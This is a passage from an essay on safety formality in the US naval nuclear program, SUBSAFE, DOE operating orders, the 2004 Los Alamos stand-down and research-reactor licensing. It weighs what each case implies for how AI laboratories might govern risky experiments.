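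The program's most famous test was a poor example of operating formality. In June 1953 the engineers planned a 24-hour run at full power, enough to give the physicists the data they needed. Rickover ordered 100 hours, roughly the time needed to cross the Atlantic. After about 60 hours, the generators began to malfunction, the nuclear instruments became erratic and a coolant pump made strange noises. Idaho National Laboratory adds that a condenser tube leaked, with radiation nearby, and that a steam generator sprang small leaks. Rickover, by then back in Washington, refused every request to stop. Hewlett and Duncan and the laboratory agree that the faults put nobody in danger, and Hewlett and Duncan say he was risking only the steam machinery. The laboratory also says an accident might have made a nuclear navy politically impossible. Under the independent approval that the Navy later practised,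 somebody outside the project could have refused permission.

The first voyage went much the same way. Minutes after *Nautilus* left the dock, an engineer reported a loud noise in one of the reduction gears. Normally the captain would have turned back, but press boats were watching and Rickover wanted to go on. The submarine continued on its other propeller while two men found and replaced a loose pin.

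The formal system developed alongside these events. In July 1953 Rickover arranged for the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers to judge *Nautilus* in stages: running at the dock, full power at the dock, sea trials, fleet service and refuelling. The advisers could approve one stage without committing to the next. The submarine's officers and crew had spent a year studying mathematics, physics and reactor engineering. A dedicated nuclear power school opened in January 1956, and the Navy issued its basic directives on operating nuclear ships in 1958, three years after the first voyage.

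The Navy imposed strict rules on construction and training while the technology was still new, but it wrote its general operating rules only after learning from the first ships. Premise A3, that procedures require a settled technology, is therefore about half right. Since some strict rules can come before the technology settles, an AI laboratory could approve the next stage of a project without having rules for all the later ones.

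### Seawolf

Rickover backed more than one design. General Electric was developing a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with its own prototype in New York State and its own submarine, *Seawolf*. Sodium reacts violently with water, and the plant needed both, so the engineers made the steam generators from double-walled tubes and put mercury between the walls. Mercury in the sodium would reveal a leak, as it did in July 1955. In August 1956, during *Seawolf*'s first full-power run, a leak led to two cracks in the steam piping and a failure in a superheater, which heats steam further after it forms.

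In November 1956 Rickover told the Commission that he would replace *Seawolf*'s reactor with a water-cooled one. He called sodium plants "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair. Hewlett and Duncan note that if *Nautilus* had failed, engineers would have had to solve the steam generator problem. The sodium plant worked, though it was worse than the water-cooled alternative. *Seawolf* kept it until a replacement was ready, and completed a 60-day submerged voyage in October 1958.

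Comparing two complete designs took about seven years, but the program rejected other ideas with much less work. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) lists studies of reactors cooled by organic liquids or gas, and of one that boiled its water, none of which went into a ship. Engineers could dismiss these designs after calculations and limited experiments because they could predict a plant's weight and hazards reasonably well.

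### The SUBSAFE boundary

*Thresher* was the first of a class of attack submarines that could dive deeper and run more quietly than the previous class. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan gave the House Science Committee the Navy's best reconstruction in October 2003. A brazed pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where spray caused electrical short circuits and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

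*Thresher* had about 3,000 such joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 per cent below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been below standard. The yard checked only as many joints as it could without delaying the ship.

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months and issued its certification criteria that December. Engineers mark a certification boundary on diagrams. It covers every structure, system and component critical to keeping water out or to surfacing after a flood, including the pressure hull, the pipes that carry seawater at depth and the system that empties the ballast tanks.

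Inside the boundary, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can verify from observations, measurements or tests. The evidence must cover the design, material, workmanship and testing. Sullivan told the committee that without it there is no basis for certification, however good the work or the worker. The requirement continues after delivery. If a mechanic opens a certified pipe to replace a valve, the yard must record what the mechanic disturbed and produce new evidence for it before the submarine can return to unrestricted diving.

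SUBSAFE also divides authority. A manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted, and a third office audits the result. This directly addresses the pressure that limited the checks on *Thresher*'s joints.

SUBSAFE does not cover weapons, fire safety, the reactor or whether the submarine can complete its mission. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson cites this narrow focus as one reason for the program's success. SUBSAFE is good evidence that a large organisation can concentrate its strictest requirements on a few functions. It gives little support to premise B4, that everything else can stay free of rules, because other Navy programs control the reactor and the weapons.

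Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under SUBSAFE. At the old rate it would have lost about twenty. The improvement is far too large to be luck, but nuclear power, better navigation and better training must account for some of it, and nobody can separate their share from SUBSAFE's.

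The boundary has needed enforcement. In the mid-1980s, audits and equipment failures exposed poor work inside it, and the Navy set up an independent office to tighten compliance. The boundary also does not protect against hazards outside it. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the certified submarine *Miami*, and the Navy scrapped it because repairs would have cost too much.

SUBSAFE also had an advantage that we cannot assume for premise B2. Submariners had known for half a century that flooding kills crews, and drawings showed which pipes were exposed to the sea. Even so, the Navy demanded this standard of proof about the pipes only after 129 people had died. An AI laboratory deciding which experiments belong inside a boundary has a shorter history of accidents to learn from and no comparable drawing to consult.

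### From the laboratory to the fleet

The program's strictest division is between developing reactors and running them at sea. Duncan explains that by law the civilian Atomic Energy Commission designed and developed the reactors, and the Navy built and operated the ships. The Department of Energy later took over the civilian role. Two laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls in Schenectady, did the design work for Rickover's headquarters.

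The prototypes are a step between the laboratories and the fleet. Engineers test new parts on them and crews train on them, and the two uses have competed for time. Rickover could have reduced the conflict by training crews on simulators, but he refused. According to Idaho National Laboratory, he said that people who learn on a simulator tend to expect no consequences.

Because of their location, the prototypes could carry a different kind of risk from the ships. *Proving the Principle* contrasts the Commission's approach to safety with the Navy's. The Commission put its test reactors in a remote desert so that distance, along with engineered safeguards, would limit the harm from an accident. A submarine crew cannot get away from its reactor, so the Navy relied on near-perfect parts and highly trained people. When General Electric built the sodium prototype at a less remote site in New York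 State, the Commission's safety committee required a steel sphere 225 feet across to enclose it. Containment of this kind lets researchers work with a plant they do not yet fully understand.

A new idea normally moves from calculation to component tests, a prototype, one ship and then a class. In natural circulation, for example, warm water rises and cooler water sinks, so a suitably designed reactor can circulate its coolant without large, noisy pumps. Engineers could not be sure that this would work in a rolling submarine, so they floated the prototype's hull section in a basin in Idaho and rocked it. The prototype reactor first ran in September 1965, and the Navy then fitted the system in a single submarine, USS *Narwhal*, which still needed its pumps at high speed.

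Smaller improvements reached the fleet through routine refuelling. The first reactor core in *Nautilus* lasted 62,000 miles, the second 90,000 and the third 140,000. Rickover also read the operating reports from every nuclear ship, and his staff sent bulletins to the fleet when one ship's problem might affect others.

Some changes could skip a stage. Bettis began work on the S5W reactor in September 1955 and built no prototype on land, because the design drew on experience with *Nautilus*. The first submarine to use it, *Skipjack*, completed its trials in March 1959, after a delay of almost a year to get coolant pumps that met the standard. By then shipyards had laid down eleven submarines for the S5W, so the Navy was still overlapping development with construction. It eventually put the design in nearly a hundred submarines. Repetition on that scale makes qualification worthwhile because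 an operator's knowledge stays useful for years, compared with eight weeks for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Rickover's control also had limits. He was responsible for the whole propulsion system on the first ship with a new reactor, but on later ships other Navy engineers could alter the steam machinery if the change did not affect the reactor. They used that freedom to introduce ways of making submarines quieter. Duncan reports that Rickover accepted some of these methods reluctantly and became a strong advocate once they proved effective. This supports B4 better than SUBSAFE does, because useful work came from people whom the strictest authority in the program could not overrule.

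For refuelling, by contrast, shipyard staff had to follow written procedures word for word, because opening a reactor risks an accidental chain reaction or exposing workers to used fuel. They consulted an open manual even to take nuts off bolts. If anyone had a doubt, work stopped, sometimes for days, until headquarters or the laboratory approved the next step.

Electric Boat first refuelled *Nautilus* in 1957, completing the work and a limited overhaul in 57 days after preparations that had begun the previous spring. The second refuelling, which began in 1959 at the naval yard in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, took almost fourteen months. Hewlett and Duncan explain that many of the yard's workers were still unprepared after months of training, supervision and scheduling were weak, and the job included heavy inspection and extensive alterations elsewhere in the ship. The comparison suggests that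 skill and preparation can affect speed more than the rules themselves, although it doesn't isolate the time added by following procedures.

With long development cycles, a ship could also become obsolete before it entered service. Knolls spent about five years on a two-reactor plant for *Triton*, a submarine meant to carry radar ahead of the fleet. By the time *Triton* went to sea in 1959, advances in radar had removed the need for it. Hewlett and Duncan attribute the slow development to the laboratory's inexperience with water-cooled reactors rather than to excessive rules. Still, an AI laboratory, whose field changes every few months, would constantly risk finishing work that was no longer needed.

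Success also made the program conservative. According to Duncan, an engineer who wanted to change something that worked had to argue "cogently and persistently" for approval. In 1962 a National Academy of Sciences panel suggested that the people who pioneer a technology are usually not the best ones to take the next major step. The Navy left Rickover in charge, and his program stayed with pressurised-water reactors. The panel may have been wrong about reactors, but if it was right, the program's later caution held back technical progress in a way that its safety record would not show.

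### A favourable case

*Nautilus* was an exceptional project. The Navy wanted one product, and Congress paid for it. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and he used each to put pressure on the other. He feared that the Soviet Union would build a nuclear submarine first, but he had no commercial rival offering the Navy a better submarine every two months. When the shipyard found faulty steam piping in September 1954, it tore the piping out and still nearly met the deadline, but a company with falling sales might have found that decision harder.

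The naval program is also a case that people remember because it succeeded. Hewlett and Duncan observe that for each technical project that met its goals after the Second World War, dozens did not. Their history and Duncan's own book were both official projects, written with access to Rickover's files, and the foreword to Duncan's book acknowledges its "special point of view". Their dates and engineering details therefore deserve more trust than their praise of the program.

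Some admirers of Rickover would copy only part of his method. *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, a War on the Rocks essay by two naval officers, proposes a Navy office for AI weapons with a powerful leader, rigorous training and clear accountability. But the officers warn against binding such weapons to rigid procedures. They argue that switching the system off might not be the safest choice in a confused battle, so operators need to understand it well enough to judge the alternatives.

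The largest difference between the naval program and AI research is how predictable the central component is. As engineers raised the power of Mark I, the heat followed their predictions, and radiation was well below the level they had calculated. Most of the trouble came from pumps, pipes and generators, which engineers already knew how to repair. In AI research, the central component is the model, and its behaviour is hard to predict.

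An AI laboratory can test in isolation an exact copy of the model it releases, while Rickover had to match two hulls 2,000 miles apart. But an exact copy helps only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. The Navy could simulate those conditions by rocking a hull in a basin because it knew what a submarine would face at sea.

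## US national laboratories: operating rules applied to researchers

In the naval program, the strictest rules applied to sailors and shipyard workers, who handled machines that other people had designed. The Department of Energy has tried applying similar rules to researchers. It owns national laboratories that universities and companies run under contract, and since 1990 it has issued orders asking those contractors for operating formality. The laboratories work with plutonium and high explosives, but also with lasers, magnets and supercomputers, so officials have had to decide how much ordinary science the rules should cover.

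### Watkins and the 1990 order

James Watkins, a retired admiral and former nuclear submariner, became Secretary of Energy in 1989. He launched a ten-point safety initiative and proposed sending inspectors, known as Tiger Teams, to check compliance at contractor-run sites. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, evaluated the department's safety programs at the department's request and described Watkins's aim as a new culture of accountability.

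The Department of Energy then issued the operating rules in July 1990 as Order 5480.19, *Conduct of Operations Requirements for DOE Facilities* (1990). Its 18 chapters cover a facility's daily operations. Operators keep a log as events happen and brief the next shift before handing over. A second qualified person checks that important valves and switches are in the right position. Staff lock and tag equipment before anyone works on it, so that nobody can switch it on by mistake. Other chapters deal with written procedures, abnormal events and the labelling of pipes.

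This guidance was meant to suit everything from large production plants to small research facilities, so it required a graded approach that took account of a facility's importance as well as its hazards. Each contractor had to prepare a document, usually a table, showing which guidelines applied, where its own policies implemented them and where it departed from them, though a departure did not in itself count as a fault.

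The department chose orders partly because they were quicker to issue than regulations, which have to go through a long public process. An order binds a contractor through its contract. Watkins explained in 1991 that he had told the department to issue updated orders without delay because rulemaking would take so long. Order 5480.19 then stayed in force for twenty years.

How much of the order came from the Navy is uncertain. The order is certainly nuclear in style, and a naval reactor operator would find the logs, handovers and second checks familiar. Watkins's career also suggests a connection, but the text does not show that anyone copied it from Rickover's program. The drafters wrote that they had drawn on "well-developed industrial operations practices", and they exempted Naval Reactors, whose director sets its rules separately. The latest version cites a guide from the Institute of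 Nuclear Power Operations, which the civilian nuclear industry runs.

By 1997 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, the Department of Energy's outside watchdog, was using a phrase close to the naval one. In *Operational Formality for Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities and Activities*, Krahn and Moury (1997) stressed that people working with hazardous materials should plan their work carefully and develop controls and procedures for it.

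### Where the rules apply

The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2010), Order 422.1, replaced the department's earlier order. It defines operations broadly enough to include print shops, computer centres and scientific research, but it applies automatically only to nuclear facilities in Hazard Categories 1, 2 and 3. It covers accelerators, lasers, explosives, and chemical and biological laboratories only if line management, the federal officials responsible for the facility, decides that it should. Those officials must consider the hazards, the consequences of a mishap and how much it could disrupt the laboratory's mission.

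The 1990 order covered every facility, and managers scaled its rules down. The 2010 order does not cover most research facilities by default, though managers can bring them in. This is close to Claim B, the idea that formality need cover only a few high-consequence operations.

A facility is in hazard Category 1 if an accident could cause significant harm beyond the site, Category 2 if it could do so elsewhere on the site, and Category 3 if it could do so only nearby. Category 1 is mainly for large reactors. Department of Energy regulations refer contractors to a technical standard that assigns the category from the facility's inventory of radioactive materials. The standard gives each isotope a threshold quantity for Category 3 and a higher one for Category 2. Staff divide the amount of each isotope in the building by its threshold and add up the fractions. A building with half the Category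 3 threshold of one isotope and six tenths of the threshold of another scores 1.1, which puts it in Category 3 although neither isotope would have done so alone.

Anyone with the inventory list can repeat this calculation before work begins. A laboratory can also qualify for lighter rules by keeping less material, which makes the building safer. By contrast, biological laboratories that argue successfully for a lower category, as Raemon's acquaintance described, get lighter rules without removing any hazard.

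But the sum counts only radioactive hazards. A laser powerful enough to blind someone scores zero, so a manager has to judge whether the operating rules apply to it. An AI laboratory would face the same problem if it sorted experiments by something easy to count, such as the computing power used in a training run. Doing so would settle most arguments about which rules applied, but some dangerous experiments would use little computing power.

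Under the 2010 order, federal officials approved the contractor's documentation for facilities inside the boundary at the start, whenever conditions changed enough to require it, and at least every three years. This was less often than a reader of Claim A might expect. Routine updates to procedures did not need new approval from Washington. The order itself did not require federal approval of each experiment, although other nuclear safety rules restricted what a facility could do. Research reactors have a more exact version of this arrangement in their approved envelopes.

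### The 2026 revision

On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy approved a much shorter order, 422.1A. Its applicability clause mentions only facilities in Categories 1 to 3 and no longer lists the lasers, accelerators and other laboratories that managers might add (*Conduct of Operations*, 2026). Under a later paragraph, program offices must still determine whether the order applies to other facilities, so they can extend it as before, but without the 2010 criteria to guide them.

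The new order covers 14 topics, down from 18 in the old one. It drops the headings on investigating abnormal events, notifications, required reading and technical procedures. Some of these may have been duplication, since the department already had a separate order on reporting incidents when 422.1 was in force, and 422.1A still requires procedures for responding to abnormal conditions. Even so, removing the heading on investigating abnormal events seems odd, because those investigations are how an organisation with a changing technology learns what its procedures should contain. The new order also drops the requirement for contractors to renew their approval every three years.

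A year earlier, the department's Office of Nuclear Energy had chosen differently for its own sites. The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2025) keeps all 18 topics, counts scientific research as operations and lets officials include facilities below Category 3. It saves time by not requiring contractors to seek renewal every three years and by requiring officials to rule on an exemption request within 14 days of receiving a substantially complete application. This looks like the better reform for fast-moving research because it shortens the wait without removing any of the subjects the rules cover.

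Order 422.1A is part of a wider initiative, originally called Project Velocity. Berkeley Lab (2026) counted about 58 directives that the Department of Energy had revised or cancelled in the first phase, 34 of them in the laboratory's own contract. In the department's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that removing unnecessary barriers would give scientists, engineers and technicians more freedom to focus on their missions. The department also said it was preserving strong protections for workers and the public, and that Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the National Academies had been recommending simpler directives for more than thirty years.

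The complaint that rules take up researchers' time is therefore old and widely shared, but the announcement contains no estimate of how many hours the old directives took or the new ones will save. Official opinion has also changed quickly. Two years earlier, a group of the department's contractors (EFCOG, 2024) brought together about 60 people to respond to a federal goal of making operations more formal.

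The effect on laboratories will take time to appear. Cancelling an order does not change a contract that already includes it, so a contractor must keep following the old requirements until the department amends the contract. Berkeley Lab expected to spend weeks and months bringing its policies and training into line with the changes.

### Los Alamos stops work

The most expensive test of operating discipline at a research laboratory came in 2004 at Los Alamos in New Mexico, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. On 7 July, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what happened.

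On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, ordered a stand-down, suspending all but essential work. Nanos was a retired vice admiral with a doctorate in physics, according to Electricity Forum's *Atomic lab chief feels power of blog*. Keilers (2004), the safety board's site representative, reported in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending July 16, 2004* that every part of the laboratory had to assess the risks of its daily activities, and that low-risk work should restart fairly quickly.

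The two disks had never existed, according to *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), an investigation by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office. The inventory contained numbers for them by mistake, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the error. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) traced public reports of this to mid-August, a month into the stand-down. The injury was real, but no secrets had gone missing from those disks.

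In the days after the order, managers from the laboratory and its federal overseer, the National Nuclear Security Administration, sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. They rated 341 as low risk, including office work and unclassified computing; 25 as moderate, such as light laboratory work; and 18 as high, including work with nuclear materials or classified disks. Activities essential to a mission or to the site's safety could continue with special oversight, whatever their rating.

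Restarting low-risk work required a one-to-one meeting between each employee and a supervisor, some reading and training, and a senior manager's approval. For the other two risk levels, teams assessed their own work, a board of senior laboratory and federal managers reviewed the results, and both the director and the head of the agency's local office had to approve the restart. High-risk work went through a further independent review. Any activity involving classified disks also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

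| Date | Low risk (341 activities) | Moderate risk (25) | High risk (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2004 | 75% approved | No figure | No figure |
| 18 August 2004 | All approved | No figure | No figure |
| 25 October 2004 | All approved | 83% approved | 21% approved |
| 16 December 2004 | All approved | All approved | 47% approved |
| 3 February 2005 | All approved | All approved | 78% approved |
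| 27 May 2005 | All approved | All approved | All approved |

Almost all work had resumed by February, but the stand-down did not officially end until May, after 315 days. The last approvals went to some hazardous activities that had continued under special oversight throughout, so the 315 days overstate how long researchers were idle.

The reviews found 3,477 safety and security problems. Staff had to correct 430 of them before restarting the activity concerned and could leave the other 3,047 until afterwards. Even the people running the restart therefore judged that about seven in eight did not justify keeping anyone from work. The laboratory might have found many of these by inspecting activities while they continued, although people probably look harder when they cannot return to their experiments until the review is finished.

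In a letter of 13 September, the independent Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2004) accepted that a stand-down of a few months was reasonable if staff monitored conditions properly, but warned that the stand-down was delaying work needed for safety. Cans of plutonium-238 were corroding, a room contaminated a year earlier still needed cleaning, drums of radioactive waste were waiting for shipment, and the laboratory had a large backlog of safety documents to update. The board suggested repairing the work-control process, whose breakdown had apparently led to the laser injury, in parallel with the restart.

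Nuclear Watch of New Mexico, a campaign group, published a more strongly worded passage from a letter that Linton Brooks, the head of the nuclear security agency, sent to Nanos. Brooks wrote that the board found the restart procedures too demanding because they required the laboratory to fix every existing problem. The group's director objected that resuming nuclear operations before resolving safety issues would make the stand-down a sham. The objection has some merit, but by then the stand-down was itself leaving hazards in place.

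### Two estimates of the cost

Los Alamos estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million, while the nuclear security agency gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO attributes the difference mostly to how the two counted people who had resumed only some of their work.

GAO gives the example of a unit with daily labour costs of $10,000, whose staff spend 40 per cent of their time on low-risk work, 50 per cent on moderate-risk work and 10 per cent on high-risk work. While all work is halted, both methods count $10,000 a day. The laboratory's method counts $6,000 a day once low-risk work resumes and $1,000 once moderate-risk work has also resumed. The agency's method counts $10,000 a day until the last activity restarts.

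GAO could not confirm either figure because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. Two weeks into the stand-down, the agency's local manager told the laboratory to track the cost. The laboratory's chief financial officer used a formula instead, arguing that proper tracking would need more than 4,000 new accounting codes and would distract staff from the restart. When the agency later asked for corrected timesheets going back to October, the laboratory replied that correcting them would take 16,000 hours and $1.6 million. The laboratory set up the codes in January 2005, after most work had resumed.

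The formula also depended on managers' estimates of how much time their staff spent at each level of risk. Some scientists barred from dangerous experiments had written papers or cleared a backlog of safer work, which had value, but not necessarily as much as the work they would otherwise have done. The laboratory left out the 15 members of the review board, who spent at least four months on the restart. It also stopped counting support staff once they were back at work, even if the activities they supported were still halted. Including them would have raised its total to about $155 million. Neither estimate covered the 3,047 problems left for later or the future cost of delayed programs.

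The true figure is probably well inside the range. The laboratory cost about $2 billion to operate in fiscal 2004, so the two estimates equal about three and ten weeks of its total spending.

Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004) reported that the stoppage cost taxpayers $4 million to $5 million a day, while a laboratory spokesman said that it cost nothing above normal operating expenses. Both statements can be true, because the government was paying the same salaries for less research. An AI company that halts its experiments is in a similar position, except that its customers can go elsewhere.

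### Delay and recovery

The stand-down delayed many important programs, but GAO reported that almost all had recovered by the end of September 2005. GAO relied heavily on program managers for this finding, though it also checked with the Defense Department, the laboratory's largest customer.

The largest of these programs was the refurbishment of the Navy's W76 warhead. Its final design review took place three months late, in May 2005, but officials still expected to produce the first refurbished warhead in September 2007 as planned. Ten of 28 milestones in the experimental programs slipped. Repairs to an X-ray machine that photographs mock weapons as they implode fell six months behind. A project to dismantle surplus weapons parts cost an extra $14 million, and the start of its main demonstration slipped by up to 18 months.

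Managers recovered time lost to the stand-down by cancelling less important tests, dropping some design options and giving scientists less time to analyse results. The team making plutonium cores for another warhead planned to produce a year's worth in ten months. Simulation staff regularly worked overtime. These measures kept most delivery dates but used up the time set aside for surprises. Most test results matched predictions, so the approach seemed to be working. For one bomb, though, tests led to design changes that Air Force officials said would have been easier to make without the stand-down.

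Exploratory research was disrupted least. Individual scientists managed much of the laboratory's research in chemistry, energy and the environment, often without firm deadlines, and GAO found little lasting effect on that work. Experiments on shared equipment were more vulnerable. Visiting researchers lost at least 135 days of magnet time at the high-field magnet laboratory, and several groups had to fly home.

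The supercomputers kept running for other laboratories, while Los Alamos scientists waited until mid-September to resume classified computing. Los Alamos also moved some testing to laboratories in California and sent staff to work at other sites under those sites' safety rules. A commercial AI laboratory could hardly expect the same help from a competitor, which supports premise A4, that rivals will not wait.

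The exceptions for essential work may have saved more money than the stand-down itself cost. Officials said stopping one shipment of nuclear fuel to France would have delayed a project by several years and added $1 billion to its cost, so they let the shipment go ahead. Another exception allowed an employee to stay in Greece and finish calibrating radiation detectors before the Athens Olympics.

These details complicate Claim B, because the number of high-risk activities is a poor measure of how much work a halt will delay. Only 18 of the 384 activities, under 5 per cent, were high risk, which supports premise B1, that few operations can cause severe harm. But many of the 18 belonged to the nuclear weapons programs, which accounted for about 65 per cent of the laboratory's operating costs. Other work also depended on these programs. For example, Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators,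 a component of every nuclear weapon, because Los Alamos was neither making nor shipping a part the generators needed.

### The argument over the safety record

Nanos blamed the incidents on staff attitudes. "This willful flouting of the rules must stop," he told staff, adding that he would restart the laboratory with ten people if he had to. He also suspended the schedule that gave employees alternate Fridays off, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *NewsLetter* announced. The laboratory fired four people and disciplined eight others. Some scientists had a bumper sticker on their cars that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab’s ‘Cowboy Culture’* (2004).

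There was evidence of safety and security problems before the shutdown. The laboratory recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. Electrical accidents had nearly killed or seriously injured workers in September 2003 and March 2004. The manager of the agency's local office, who had arrived in April 2004, thought the laboratory was ten years behind the department's other sites in safety practice. He had discussed standing down one facility at a time, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan when Nanos stopped all work.

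Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist with 32 years at Los Alamos, disputed the director's account in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (2004). He compared rates of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 person-years of work. By this measure, Los Alamos had been the safest of the comparable laboratories since 2000 and had even done better than DuPont, a chemical company with a strong reputation for safety. He argued that if the culture was no worse than elsewhere, it could not justify closing the whole laboratory.

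Lee McAtee, head of the laboratory's health and safety division, replied in Physics Today's *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005). He compared Los Alamos with all 27 of the department's research contractors and found it slightly worse than average, with a rate of 1.9 against 1.7. Its rate had fallen from 6.0 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001, then begun to rise. McAtee said Nanos had acted because he had little confidence that the laboratory had identified its risks. A safety consultant to the laboratory added that 250 to 300 significant injuries still occurred each year.

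Holian (2005) replied in the same exchange by comparing only laboratories that did similar work. Los Alamos had a rate of 1.9 at the end of 2003, compared with 2.3 at Oak Ridge, 3.2 at Sandia and 3.3 at Lawrence Livermore. In his figures, which included outside contractors, the Los Alamos rate had stayed between 1.8 and 2.0 since 2000, with no clear rise.

Holian was right that Los Alamos did not have an unusually poor injury record for a weapons laboratory. Nanos disagreed with his article and implied that it contained errors but did not identify any, according to Physics Today (2005). The injury rate was a poor way to settle the argument. It includes cuts and falls as well as serious accidents, and a laboratory can have few injuries while running an unacceptable risk of a rare disaster. It is even less informative about security. Holian suggested that people who work safely probably also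 take care with secrets, but this was a guess, and he acknowledged that the evidence on security was anecdotal.

Holian's injury figures cast doubt on the idea that a halt makes people safer. The injury rate was 2.0 for the first half of 2004 and 2.5 for the first nine months. If people worked about the same number of hours in each quarter, the rate from July to September was about 3.5. Holian blamed stress and the rush to meet restart deadlines. Employees under scrutiny may also have reported minor injuries they would previously have ignored, and the figures fit either explanation.

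The stand-down also did not end the behaviour that had prompted it. In March 2005 several employees inhaled radioactive contamination after removing their safety equipment in a contaminated area. In June two more inhaled fumes while mixing acids, and one waited seven weeks to tell managers despite having gone to hospital. Laboratory officials told GAO that staff had rules and knew them, but that the problem was a long-standing belief that the precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary.

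Holian thought that managers could improve safety only by listening to workers and winning their support. The department had similarly advised in its 1990 order that people support standards more eagerly when they have helped write them. Having AI researchers help write their own procedures might ease Raemon's worry that employees who doubt the danger will work around the rules.

### The price of rules and the price of a halt

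The $121 million and $370 million figures are estimates of what it cost to stop Los Alamos and restart it. Critics of formality could easily misuse them as estimates of the cost of keeping logs, following procedures or having a second person check a valve. Nobody at Los Alamos measured that cost, and GAO did not try to. A task force had told the laboratory's management in 2001 that employees saw excessive safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their science, but it was reporting their opinions, not a measured cost.

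Good standing rules may save money if they prevent halts. Suppose a laboratory has one stand-down like that of 2004 every ten years. Spread over the decade, it would cost 0.6 to 1.9 per cent of annual spending, or 15 to 45 minutes of a 40-hour week. Rules that prevented the stand-down and took less time than this would save money, even before counting any injuries they avoided. Rules that took half a day a week would need a better justification. The ten-year interval is only an assumption, but smaller halts were common. The Stanford Linear Accelerator Center closed from October 2004 to March 2005 after a serious electrical injury, and Lawrence Livermore halted work in its plutonium facility for much of 2005.

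The cost of a halt depends heavily on how much work it covers. On 23 July 2004 the Deputy Secretary of Energy told every site in the department that used the most sensitive classified disks to stop using them until staff had counted and secured them. Other work could continue during the count, and almost all the sites resumed using the disks within six weeks. Excluding Los Alamos, the sites reported costs of $13.2 million, about a ninth of the lower estimate for the Los Alamos stand-down. The ratio is rough because the sites used different accounting methods.

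Los Alamos also reduced its need for rules by permanently cutting the number of classified disks and similar items it held. In late 2003 it had more than 80,000. It moved information onto secure networks and destroyed the surplus, leaving about 20,000 in 20 central libraries by March 2005. Specialists at first counted them every day, but in February the agency allowed weekly counts. Having fewer disks made the checks easier and gave people fewer chances to lose one. An AI laboratory could similarly reduce the number of experiments with live internet access before writing detailed procedures for the rest.

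Much of the expense at Los Alamos came from making decisions during a crisis. Managers ranked the 384 activities only after stopping them, then wrote the restart requirements while thousands of employees waited. A laboratory that already had such a ranking, and restart conditions for each kind of work, could have stopped the few activities in doubt and left most people working. The same preparation would have helped OpenAI in 2026, when it paused some training and then had to decide what could safely resume.

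## Research reactors: approving a class of experiments in advance

A research reactor's staff rank their experiments by hazard before anyone arrives with a sample, whereas Los Alamos ranked its activities only after its director had stopped them. The reactor staff and their regulator agree beforehand on limits that form an approved envelope. Changes or experiments within it need no new outside approval, and an experiment can go ahead on a local signature.

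### What the licence fixes

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments rather than heat for electricity. Reed College's small reactor in Oregon is most often used to find out which elements a sample contains, and the reactor's *Reed Reactor Experimenter Information* describes the steps. Staff seal the sample in plastic vials and put it in the reactor, where some of its atoms absorb neutrons and become radioactive. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector can identify the elements present, often in amounts far below a microgram. Researchers have used the method at Reed to trace trade routes and match gunpowder to guns.

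Small reactors do a lot of this work. The Oregon State University Radiation Center's *Radiation Center and TRIGA Reactor Annual Report* (2025) reports that 2,152 samples were irradiated in the year to June 2025, or about 41 a week. The reactor's operators include students.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these reactors in the United States, and each licence caps the reactor's power. The NRC's *Facility License No. R-79* (2009) allows Missouri University of Science and Technology 200 kilowatts of heat, whereas a large power station's reactor produces about three million kilowatts. Each licence also requires the operator to follow technical specifications, such as the limit on fuel temperature in the NRC's *Technical Specifications and Basis for the Oregon State University TRIGA Reactor*. A separate safety analysis report describes the plant, the accidents that engineers have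 considered and the calculated effects of each. According to the NRC, these documents and a local review process keep experiments "enveloped within the facility license".

Federal decisions can take a long time. The University of Texas at Austin received a twenty-year reactor licence in January 1992, most recently amended as the NRC's *Facility License No. R-129* (2023). The NRC's 2016 notice, *University of Texas*, announced that the agency was considering a renewal. The NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) shows that it was still considering one in March 2026. The reactor ran in the meantime, and renewing a whole licence is a far bigger job than approving one experiment. Still, a university that needed a federal decision for every new kind of sample would do very little research.

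### The questions in 10 CFR 50.59

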